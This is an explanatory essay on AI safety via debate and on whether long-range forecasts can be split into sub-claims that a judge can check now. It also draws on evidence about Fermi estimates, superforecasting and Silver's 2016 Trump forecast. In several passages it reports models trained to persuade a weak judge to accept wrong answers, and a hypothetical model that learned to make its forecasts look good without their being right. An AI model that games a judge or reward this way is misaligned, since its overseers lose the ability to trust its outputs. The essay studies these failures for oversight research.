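# Breaking long-range forecasts into claims that an AI debate judge can check today

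## What a debate judge can check in a forecast

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another AI model. The judge's verdict determines their reward, which is zero-sum. The idea is that someone who cannot tell whether an expert's answer is right may still be able to tell which of two experts has the better argument.

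A forecast resolves when events give it a definite answer. A long-range forecast, such as one about 2050, resolves too late to help judge or train the debaters, so the judge has only their arguments. The debaters would therefore have to break the forecast into sub-claims, which are smaller claims that support it, and the judge would have to be able to check enough of them now.

### How debate works

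In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The debaters can be two copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched, and they train by playing the game repeatedly. After training, the model answers questions without a debate, having learned, if all goes well, that only defensible answers win.

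The paper's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because switching counts as admitting defeat.

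The question was about a future trip, but the argument came down to something the judge can look up, which is how long the passport office takes. The service currently takes two weeks. It is still a prediction that this passport will arrive before the flight, but the record of past passports is so long that hardly anyone would dispute it. A forecast about 2050 rarely comes down to a prediction that short-range and safe.

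The debaters also left most of the subject alone, including any comparison of beaches. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI who had run debates between people, described this to Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP as taking one path down a tree. The answer is at the top, the claims that support it branch out below, and the opponent looks for a branch with a flaw. If an opponent who was free to challenge any claim ends up at one that holds, the judge has some reason to trust the branches that nobody visited, but only to the extent that the opponent is good at finding flaws.

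All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post with the same title as the paper, illustrates the claim with a game about a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge can't. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and points to the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims it shows a dog, has to explain the green patch, so he calls it a blade of grass. But grass would leave green above or below the patch, so he needs another lie to explain why there is none. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The honest player tended to win when OpenAI's staff played this informally. In a more formal test, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time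 when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

In both games the debaters could choose which pixel to show but could not fake it. Irving and colleagues treat this as a condition of the method, writing that there is no useful debate about a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. The outcome of a long-range forecast is likewise hidden from the judge during the debate.

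Whether the central claim holds for a given kind of judge is an empirical question, and recent results differ. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title, while *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises more concern about human judges, with whom rhetoric can reduce the true side's advantage.

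### Why a distant outcome is no help

Waiting for the outcome is a simpler way to check a short-range forecast than debating it. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model with rewards given only after real events have resolved, with large penalties for confident mistakes. Even then, the signal is poor because, as *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out, outcomes come late and a lucky guess can be right while a well-supported forecast is wrong. For a question about 2050, the reward would come decades after the training run.

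When a forecast's outcome won't be known in time for training, the model has to be graded on a substitute, which shapes what it learns. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun for the research group Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical model called Requiem whose one-week forecasts are excellent and whose three-month forecasts are well written but wrong. In training, its short forecasts were graded against what happened, while a reward model graded the long ones immediately by how good they looked, so Requiem learned to make them look good. The same thing could happen to debaters whose judge can't tell a sound forecast from a polished one.

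Arun's own remedy is a chain of short forecasts, in which the model predicts what it will itself predict a month later, and so on until the real event settles the last forecast. Nothing is checked against the real event until the chain ends. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes a different method, Reciprocal Scoring, which tests how well human forecasters predict one another's judgments on topics that resist objective scoring. This gives a score today, but the score measures how well a forecaster knows what other good forecasters think, and they may all be wrong about the far future.

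Debate doesn't need outcomes as a reward either, at least where a judge can follow the work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge as the only reward. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong solutions. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the best accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. The gain depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

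Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped a weaker judge of code and logic puzzles in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of summarising them.

A careful judge can find the mistake in a wrong proof or a broken program by reading it, but a forecast for 2050 may contain no visible mistake and still be badly off. This also makes it hard to measure how good the judge is. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the code and logic experiment, explains that the researchers would have liked to study harder material, such as research proposals, but nobody could have said whether the judge's labels were right. Researchers testing a judge on long-range forecasts have the same problem,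 because they can't see the answers either.

### Four kinds of sub-claim

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether trains will run through a new undersea tunnel between two countries by 2050. (The tunnel and the numbers are made up.) Alice has to defend her estimate of a 10% chance against Bob, who thinks it is much too low.

Some of her claims will be *present facts*, which describe how things are or were. For example, she might say that the two governments signed an agreement to study the route, or that neither budget has money for digging. The judge checks a present fact by looking it up.

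A judge who can check only a few of the debaters' claims may do worse than one who can check none, though a judge who can check everything does well. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small experiment with 106 questions about fictional countries, in which the judge could send yes-or-no queries about the debaters' factual claims to a model that had the full text. With the stronger of two judges, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates when the judge had no queries and 9.4% when it had two. With the weaker judge, the figures were 18.6% and 26.1%. The weaker judge's mistakes came mostly from confirming a true but irrelevant claim and then trusting the debater who had made it. The stronger judge's new errors came more often from the answering model, which wrongly answered that true statements were false, and that is more a fault of the set-up than of debate. With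 twenty queries, the stronger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. A judge assessing a forecast will usually be able to check only a little, because present facts are only part of the case.

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in a stated set of comparable past cases. Alice might say that 12 of 30 long rail tunnels opened within thirteen years of the first digging. The judge can check this by counting, and Irving and colleagues describe a procedure for counts too long for the judge to do, using prime numbers as their example. Alice states how many primes there are up to some limit and how many of them fall in the lower half. Bob says which half she has wrong, she splits that half again, and they repeat this until they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. The same procedure would reduce a dispute over a long list of tunnels to one tunnel and its opening date, provided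 the judge can follow how the debaters divide the list. Splitting the list doesn't show that rail tunnels are the right comparison. Bob may prefer undersea tunnels, or all cross-border projects, and each set will give its own rate.

The third kind is the *conditional step*, the probability of one event given that the earlier events in the chain have happened. For example, Alice says that if the governments sign a treaty, there is a 40% chance that digging starts by 2037. The judge can't check the 40% itself against any present fact. The judge can check that Alice has assumed the treaty rather than quoted the odds for governments in general, that the facts and base rates she cites are correct, and that she doesn't contradict herself. How much this evidence should move the number is a matter of judgment. Waiting until 2037 would not settle whether 40% was right, because digging could start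 by then whether the probability was 40% or 80%.

Barnes told Filan about a related kind of knowledge, a rule of thumb that worked on all the data a model has seen, which debate extracts badly if at all. The judge would have to go through the data to check the rule. Much forecasting skill may be like that, in which case a debater could win by explaining well even if the opponent forecasts better.

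Finally, Alice needs a *completeness claim*, that her listed steps or routes leave out nothing that matters to the outcome. Debate is better at refuting this claim than confirming it. Bob can refute it by naming one missing route, and the judge can often see at once that it is possible. If Bob names none, the judge learns only that Bob didn't find one.

### Multiplying the steps

The rule for combining steps is the chain rule of probability:

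P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

| Step | Alice's number | What the judge can check today | What stays a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the governments sign a treaty by 2032 | 0.5 | The study agreement exists | How often such agreements lead to treaties between countries like these |
| B: digging starts by 2037, given A | 0.4 | Neither budget has money for it yet | How far a treaty would change that |
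| C: trains run by 2050, given A and B | 0.5 | 12 of 30 past tunnels opened within thirteen years | Why this tunnel deserves 0.5 and not 0.4 |

The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. The judge can check the multiplication by hand and the middle column against published sources, but these checks don't show whether the last column is right. The chain rule is a theorem, so Bob can't dispute it. It guarantees that the 10% follows from the three numbers, but not that the numbers are good estimates.

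The 10% is only part of the answer, because trains could also run by 2050 after a treaty signed in 2033, or through a tunnel that a private company digs without any treaty. If those routes together have a 5% chance, the answer is 15%, and no figure in the table has to change.

Small errors are harder to spot than missing routes. Suppose each of Alice's numbers is ten percentage points too low. The right product is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18, nearly twice hers, but few judges would feel sure enough to fault a 0.5 that should have been 0.6. If each of ten steps is too high by a tenth of its true value, the result is about 2.6 times too high. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but a debater who wants a particular answer has an incentive to err in the same direction at each step, so the errors accumulate.

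Irving and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in 2018. Their splitting procedure can also check a long simulation by narrowing the dispute to one step, as long as each state follows from the last by a fixed rule. If the simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can pick a run of events in which every step is plausible but the whole is wildly improbable. The opponent might find some quantity that drifts in a way chance would not produce, but Irving and colleagues doubted that one always exists. The opponent might instead present a second plausible run that ends somewhere else, but this works just as well against an honest debater. They left the problem open. For arguments that combine many weak points, they suggested making debaters state their confidence in each, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the other debater had overstated their confidence in it.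 That helps with gross overstatement, but someone must still persuade the judge that 0.5 should have been 0.6, and Irving and colleagues concede that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

Whether debate could handle long-horizon forecasts depends on two questions. The first is whether the part that nobody can check shrinks as the debaters break a forecast into finer pieces, or whether each conditional step only splits into smaller conditional steps. Human forecasters have long experience with this question through Fermi estimation, which breaks a problem into parts and combines rough estimates of them. The second question is whether small errors along the chain escape notice. Debate researchers have studied this under the names "obfuscated arguments" and "stability". Obfuscated arguments are long false arguments in which neither debater can find the false step. Stability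 is the property that small errors in the sub-claims can cause only small errors in the conclusion.

No published experiment appears to have put long-range forecasts through such a debate. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) comes fairly close: language models reviewed one another's forecasts on 202 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But those questions had already resolved, and the models collaborated, with no judge to persuade. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt for a single model to simulate a three-turn debate with itself before giving a probability, also without a judge or reward. The available evidence comes from forecasts that people or models broke down without an opponent, and from debates about questions whose answers somebody already knew.

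## Fermi estimates and superforecasters

Fermi estimation is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had his students estimate quantities they knew almost nothing about by breaking each estimate into smaller ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recommend the same method for forecasts in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). Breaking up a forecast makes it easier to inspect, but the evidence that it also improves accuracy is good for some kinds of question and poor for others.

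### Piano tuners in Chicago

Fermi's best-known question was how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. The worked answer in Outlook Business' *Upgrading Your Vision*, adapted from the psychologist Daniel Levitin, needs four numbers: how many pianos the city has, how often each needs tuning, how long a tuning takes, and how many hours a year a tuner works.

The estimator is 90% sure that Chicago has between 1.5 and 3.5 million people, and takes the midpoint, 2.5 million. He guesses that one person in a hundred owns a piano and that schools, bars and concert halls own as many again, which makes 50,000 pianos. Each needs tuning once a year, and a tuning takes two hours. A tuner works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks but spends a fifth of that time travelling, which leaves 1,600 hours. So the number of tuners is

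50,000 × 1 × 2 ÷ 1,600 = 62.5

Levitin found 83 listings in the Chicago yellow pages, some of them duplicates, so the estimate is about right, even though most of its inputs were guesses.

Another version, which AAMT's *Piano tuners* attributes to Fermi, gives 150 tuners for the Chicago of his day. It starts from 3 million people in families of four, with a piano in every fifth home. That makes 150,000 pianos, three times as many as in Levitin's version. But its guess for how many pianos a tuner services in a year is also higher, at 1,000 instead of 800, which happens to offset part of the difference and leaves the two answers a factor of 2.4 apart.

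If two debaters disagreed about the number of piano tuners, they would soon be arguing about how many homes have a piano, which a survey could settle. Every input to the estimate is a present fact that somebody could collect, and somebody could also count the tuners directly.

### Polonium in Arafat's remains

Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, died in a French hospital in November 2004 of an unknown cause. In July 2012 researchers in Lausanne reported unnaturally high levels of polonium-210, a radioactive poison, on some of his belongings, and his widow then allowed a Swiss and a French team to test his body. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, was running a forecasting tournament at the time and asked the forecasters whether either team would find elevated levels of polonium in the remains.

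Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* follows the book's treatment of this question at length. Whether Israel poisoned Arafat is a different question, though most people would start there. Israel could have poisoned him without leaving detectable traces, and the laboratories could find polonium that someone else had put there. In *Superforecasting*, a talk named after the book, Gardner (2016) listed three routes to a "yes": Israel poisoned him, a Palestinian rival did, or someone planted the polonium. All three require polonium to be detectable eight years after death.

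Bill Flack, one of the tournament's most accurate forecasters, asked what the first route would require. Israel would need access to polonium, a way to give it to Arafat, and enough reason to take the risk. The table sorts the questions by what a judge could have done with them.

| Sub-question | Kind | What a judge could have checked in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a laboratory detect polonium after eight years? | Present fact | The decay rate and the sensitivity of the instruments |
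| Did Israel have polonium and a way to use it? | Present fact, perhaps a secret one | Published reports on Israel's nuclear programme |
| Did Israel want Arafat dead enough to take the risk? | Judgment about the past | Earlier Israeli attempts on his life |
| How often do tests on a body exhumed on suspicion of poisoning find poison? | Base rate | Very little, since nobody had a list of such cases |
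| If he was poisoned with polonium, would at least one team report it? | Conditional step | The error rates of the tests |
| Are there only three routes to "yes"? | Completeness claim | Whether anyone could name a fourth, such as a faulty reading |

The detection question depended on physics. Polonium-210 loses half its atoms every 138 days, so less than one two-millionth is left after eight years, and a judge could have asked whether any instrument can detect so little. The question about Israel's motives also concerned the past, but a judge could not have settled it by looking things up.

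Tetlock and Gardner advise forecasters to take the *outside view* first, by asking how often something happens in comparable cases, and only then the *inside view*, by studying the particulars of the case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the difference while writing a school textbook with a team in Israel. Judging from its own progress, the team expected to finish in two to three years. It then considered similar teams, some of which never finished, while the rest took about seven years. The book took eight years, and schools never used it.

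For Arafat there was no such record. Tetlock and Gardner reasoned that courts and investigators don't exhume a famous man without some grounds for suspicion, so the chance of finding poison must be at least 20%. They set the upper limit at 80%, because evidence strong enough to justify a higher number would have come out before the burial. They took the midpoint, 50%, as the outside view. A debater who called this a base rate would be overstating it, since nobody had counted any cases. A judge could follow the reasoning for both limits but couldn't check either number.

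The forecaster then takes the inside view, researching each route and moving the forecast up or down. If the routes exclude one another, the forecaster can calculate the probability of "yes" by multiplying the probability of each route by the probability that a team reports polonium given that route, then adding the results. How much the second laboratory raises the total depends on whether the two teams' results are independent. Suppose that each team has a 50% chance of detecting polonium that is there. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If they use such similar methods on the same body that they succeed or fail together, the chance is still 50%. A debater who wanted a high number could assume independence without saying so, and the arithmetic would still be correct.

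The Swiss team reported elevated levels in November 2013, so the answer was yes. One outcome isn't enough to tell whether 50% was a good starting estimate. The question was also easier to break into present facts than a forecast about 2050 would be, because when the forecasters first saw it, the polonium was already either in the body or not, and only the tests were still to come.

### Choosing the comparison class

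Where records exist, the base rate still depends on which cases the forecaster counts, as with Alice's tunnels. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) contains a real example. In 1988 and again in 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters which of 21 candidates would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over the following 25 years, the answer to five of the 42 questions was "yes" (once for India, and twice each for Pakistan and North Korea, which were on both lists), a base rate of 12%. If the lists had included all of the world's roughly 200 states, the base rate would have been five in 400, or about 1%.

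Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether Egypt, which was on both lists, will declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years. Alice says 1%, counting all states, and Bob says 12%, counting only plausible candidates. Both have counted correctly, and both classes are defensible. Alice doesn't have to decide which states are plausible candidates, while Bob leaves out countries like Iceland and Fiji, which have little in common with Egypt here. Tetlock and his co-authors chose states that had a current weapons programme, an abandoned one, or an evident capacity to build a bomb. A judge can check whether Egypt meets one of these conditions, but not whether they are the right ones to use.

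Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". He also notes that superforecasters often average the rates from several classes. In a debate, the debaters would then argue about which classes belong in the average.

A narrow reference class can also contain too few cases to support a firm conclusion. The Commoncog article describes how its author, worried that a recession in China would spread to the world, was reassured to find that all four global recessions since the 1970s had begun in the United States. But even if three in ten global recessions began elsewhere, there would be about a one in four chance that all four began in the United States (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

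### Experiments with quantities

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested whether breaking up a quantity improves estimates of it. The researchers recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them either to estimate quantities directly or to estimate the parts of a ready-made breakdown. The participants made 1,078 estimates across ten quantities. Six of the quantities were "extreme", meaning that the true value had at least seven digits, and people were very unsure of them.

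MacGregor and Armstrong measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the true value divided by the estimate if the estimate is too low. A perfect estimate scores 1, and one that is ten times too high or too low scores 10. The table gives the average (geometric mean) error ratio for each quantity.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|
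| **Extreme** | | |
| US car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Area of the United States | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| **Not extreme** | | |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
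| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six extreme quantities, though only the gains for accidents, wheat and area were statistically significant. It worsened estimates of three of the other four. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain for extreme quantities as roughly twenty-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

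They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. Decomposition improved the estimates for all nine extreme quantities but had no overall effect on the six that were not extreme. In one experiment, it cut the typical error ratio for six of the extreme quantities from 99.3 to 3.0.

Breaking down the question about Argentine immigrants made the result nearly ten times worse than a direct guess. People had to work from the US population, and their typical estimate of it was wrong by a factor of almost two. They also disagreed about the parts as much as other people disagreed about the whole, so splitting the question had replaced one hard guess with several that were no easier.

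MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition needs a target that is hard to estimate and parts that are easier. The errors in the parts should also not all run in the same direction, as they might in Alice's tunnel forecast. A later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning about correlated errors and recommends trying several breakdowns of the same problem. That advice would suit a debate, where each debater could offer a breakdown and the judge could see how far the answers differ. It would help less if both debaters relied on the same mistaken number.

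MacGregor and Armstrong's volunteers, unlike debaters, had nothing to gain from any particular answer, so they are a favourable case.

An example in the paper is relevant to how well a judge would notice a bad number. An article that Armstrong co-wrote in 1975 reported that a radio station received 66.5 billion cards, when the correct figure was 66.5 million. The authors missed the error in proofreading, and later papers repeated the figure without question. Readers who didn't check the source had no sense of whether the number was a thousand times too big.

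Decomposition also did not make estimates more precise. Of the direct estimates, 10.9% fell within 10% of the true value, compared with 9.0% of the decomposed ones. Where decomposition helped, it kept people from making very large errors.

### Probabilities of events

Probabilities rarely leave room for such large errors. If the right answer for the undersea tunnel is 18%, Alice's 10% is off by a factor of less than two, and decomposition brought little or no gain for quantities that people already estimated that well. Very small probabilities may be different, such as an American's risk of dying from botulism next year, which is about one in 100 million. MacGregor and Armstrong, who give this example, expected such numbers to confuse people as much as very large ones, but they tested only large ones.

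There is little direct evidence on whether decomposition improves probability forecasts. Few experiments have compared forecasters who decomposed with a control group who did not, and the best-known ones used time series. People extrapolating a series did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random part separately. That task is rather different from multiplying the probability of a treaty by the probability that digging follows. Some critics argue that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages reliably makes events look too unlikely, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Breaking up a forecast can also make it less accurate if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the forecaster tires of answering so many questions.

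Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* recommends splitting a question into parts, estimating each part independently and recombining the estimates. This works for estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago, because the time a tuning takes doesn't depend on the city's population. It can fail for a chain of events, because the probability of each step has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened.

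People who recommend decomposition often have in mind the evidence from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It won IARPA's 2011–2015 tournament, whose questions mostly resolved within a year. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities, which the organisers scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The project's combined forecasts beat those of the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Each year it also put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own. About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, so their success was not mostly luck.

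The project also ran a randomised trial of forecasting training that took less than an hour. Kokotajlo reports that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. In the first year it had two modules. One taught comparison classes and base rates, averaging, the use of statistical models and the avoidance of common biases. The other taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up, challenge assumptions, look for the main causes, and consider best and worst cases. No group learned decomposition alone, so the trial can't show what decomposition contributed. In the book, breaking a problem into parts is one of eleven pieces of advice.

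The researchers asked trained forecasters which of the principles they had used for each forecast, to see which ones helped. Only using comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. Kokotajlo wonders whether this is because questions with a good comparison class are easier to begin with.

The training also led people to work more. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question, compared with 1.90 for untrained ones, and people who updated more often tended to score better. Kokotajlo thinks the training also had a direct effect on scores.

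Decomposition raises the same difficulty, because it makes people think for longer. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, the people who decomposed had half as many problems to do because each took longer, so some of the gain could have come from the extra time. A fair test of decomposition for probabilities would give everyone the same time per question and assign the method at random. At twenty minutes a question, four forecasters working in parallel could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, but scoring would have to wait until the questions resolved.

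### Forecasts over 25 years

The main obstacle to testing long-range forecasts is the wait for them to resolve. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. Most arguments about whether such forecasts can work rest on a few striking successes or failures. Old forecasts are a poor substitute for an experiment because many are too vague to score and, according to Open Philanthropy, statistics that were reliable when someone made the forecast may not be reliable when it falls due. In a 2015 passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock wrote that nobody had shown any ability to predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

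The 1988 and 1997 questions about nuclear powers let Tetlock look again. By 2022, the outcomes of the 25-year forecasts were known, as were those of 1997 forecasts about changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists with educated non-specialists and with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that always gave the base rate. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because the researchers calculated the rate from what happened.

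On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both rules by wide margins at ten and 25 years, and the non-specialists mostly beat them too, but by less. The average Brier score was 0.034 for specialists and 0.057 for non-specialists. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, both groups again beat the base rate, but specialists did no better than non-specialists (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew two and a half times as fast per year as they did on nuclear weapons.

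So over 25 years, some forecasters did better than a base rate, even one taken from the future. Detailed knowledge of the cases helped on one topic, though the evidence is slight. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 took part in 1997. The "yes" answers on nuclear weapons came from only three countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that this biased the test in the forecasters' favor. The forecasters also worked fast, at about one country a minute, without writing out any steps. It is unknown whether they could have broken their judgments into claims that an outsider could check, or whether doing so would have improved those judgments.

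One of the researchers' tests needed no outcome at all. If the risk of an event is the same in every period, then the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

where f is the probability for one period. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year comes to 63.4% over a century. Forecasters' answers for ten and 25 years were closer to this formula than to simple addition, but when they started from a five-year risk of 10% or more, they usually raised it too little as the period grew.

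A judge could apply the formula to forecasts that are still open. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5% within ten years and 40% within a hundred. A steady 5% per decade gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, which matches their hundred-year forecast. Non-specialists said 13% and 42%, but a steady 13% per decade would give 75%. The comparison is rough because these are group averages. A non-specialist might also have had good reasons to expect the danger to fall, and the judge could ask for them in a debate. As with the chain rule, forecasts that pass this check can still rest on a wrong ten-year estimate.

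## A six-stage forecast of Donald Trump's 2016 nomination

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician and founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver was well known for his accurate state-by-state forecasts of the 2012 election. He split the nomination into six stages and multiplied their probabilities, as Alice did for the tunnel. Trump won the nomination the next year. People still disagree about whether Silver misused a sound method or whether the method itself leads people to estimates that are too low.

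### Six stages at 50%

Candidates for the nomination collect delegates state by state from February to June, and the winner needs a majority of them at the party's summer convention. Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", set out what Trump would have to survive. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire" (the first two states to vote), "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each one, which gives

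0.5⁶ = 0.0156

or about 2%.

Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes Silver on how FiveThirtyEight's estimate later rose to 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December, and 12 to 13% in early January. No state had voted by early January, so Trump could have passed two stages at most. With four stages left at 50% each, his chance would have been 0.5⁴, or 6%. FiveThirtyEight's estimate was already twice that, so its forecasters can't still have believed all six of the original numbers. A judge could have pointed this out at the time, without knowing who would win.

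In May 2016 Silver published a retrospective, "How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump". In a passage quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that a 2% or 5% chance of Trump winning the nomination had been too low, but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". He thought most of the problem was that the early forecasts were subjective odds written as percentages, with no statistical model behind them. Fortune (2016) reports that he didn't build a model because the current nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy. The two parties made 22 nominations in the eleven elections from 1972 to 2012, and in several of those a sitting president had little opposition.

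Many facts could be checked in August 2015, but they supported different forecasts. In Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, the election forecaster Sam Wang recalls that the polls were starting to favour Trump, while fundraising and support within the party favoured someone else. Two debaters could have cited these facts truthfully against each other. The judge would then have had to decide how much weight to give a summer poll, with very few past contests to learn from.

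### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's article as an example of a style of argument that he thinks people should avoid altogether. Someone lists the stages that must come before an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky objects that this can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that go on to happen, and he describes three faults in the method.

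The first is that people don't really condition each stage on the earlier ones. The fifth number in Silver's chain should have been Trump's chance of collecting enough delegates, given that he had survived months of scrutiny and the early states and outlasted most of his rivals. A candidate who has done all that is much stronger than Trump looked in August 2015. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the August Trump trying to win delegates in the spring. Knowing the chain rule doesn't prevent this mistake, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

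The second fault is leaving out other routes, so that the forecaster treats a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

The third is that people avoid probabilities near 1. If a forecaster never goes above 95%, a chain of twenty steps comes out at 36% at most (0.95²⁰), even if every step is certain. Someone who wants a low answer can therefore get one by adding steps.

When Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had passed the first four stages and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Silver's numbers for the last two stages implied 25%. To match the market, those stages would need probabilities of about 90% and 80%. Yudkowsky points out how overconfident these would have sounded without a market price. They would sound just as overconfident in a debate, and a judge who has learned to distrust high numbers would be inclined at every step to side with the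 debater who says 50%.

### The method or its use

The usual reply is that the method is fine and these are mistakes in using it. Since the chain rule is a theorem, a wrong answer has to come from wrong probabilities or from leaving out ways the event could happen. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" blurs the difference between breaking an event into stages and doing it badly. One comment quotes a Good Judgment Project participant who remembered the top forecasters using stages all the time.

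Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive people frozen at death. Kaufman defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and that he had set the probability at which he would sign up before building the model. He thinks that going through the steps is useful when a forecaster has little else to go on, and that it guards against over-optimistic plans.

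One commenter on Yudkowsky's post still thought Kaufman had probably made the first mistake. By the commenter's reading, Kaufman's roughly 30 probabilities implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Somebody would have to redo this reasoning for every later step. Kaufman revised his model after others criticised it. He removed steps that were very likely to succeed, and he cut the probability he had set aside for "other" problems because the discussion had made him more confident that his list was complete.

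On the other side, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying stage probabilities gives systematically low answers, even when the probabilities are conditional. Nobody in this dispute has the evidence to settle how often this happens, which would take a large collection of staged forecasts, including those that gave 2% to events that never happened. Critics remember Silver's forecast because it failed, but the same six stages would have looked right for each of the other 16 Republican candidates.

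Silver's forecast can be checked for each of the three faults, and the evidence for poor conditioning is good. If the market's 75% replaces his 25% for the last two stages and nothing else changes, Trump's chance of nomination rises from 1.6% to 0.5⁴ × 0.75 = 4.7%, three times as high. This comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because traders in March knew how Trump had got through the first four stages, while a forecaster in August had to allow for him getting through them less convincingly. The right August estimate for the last two stages may have been well below 75%, but it was probably also well above 25%.

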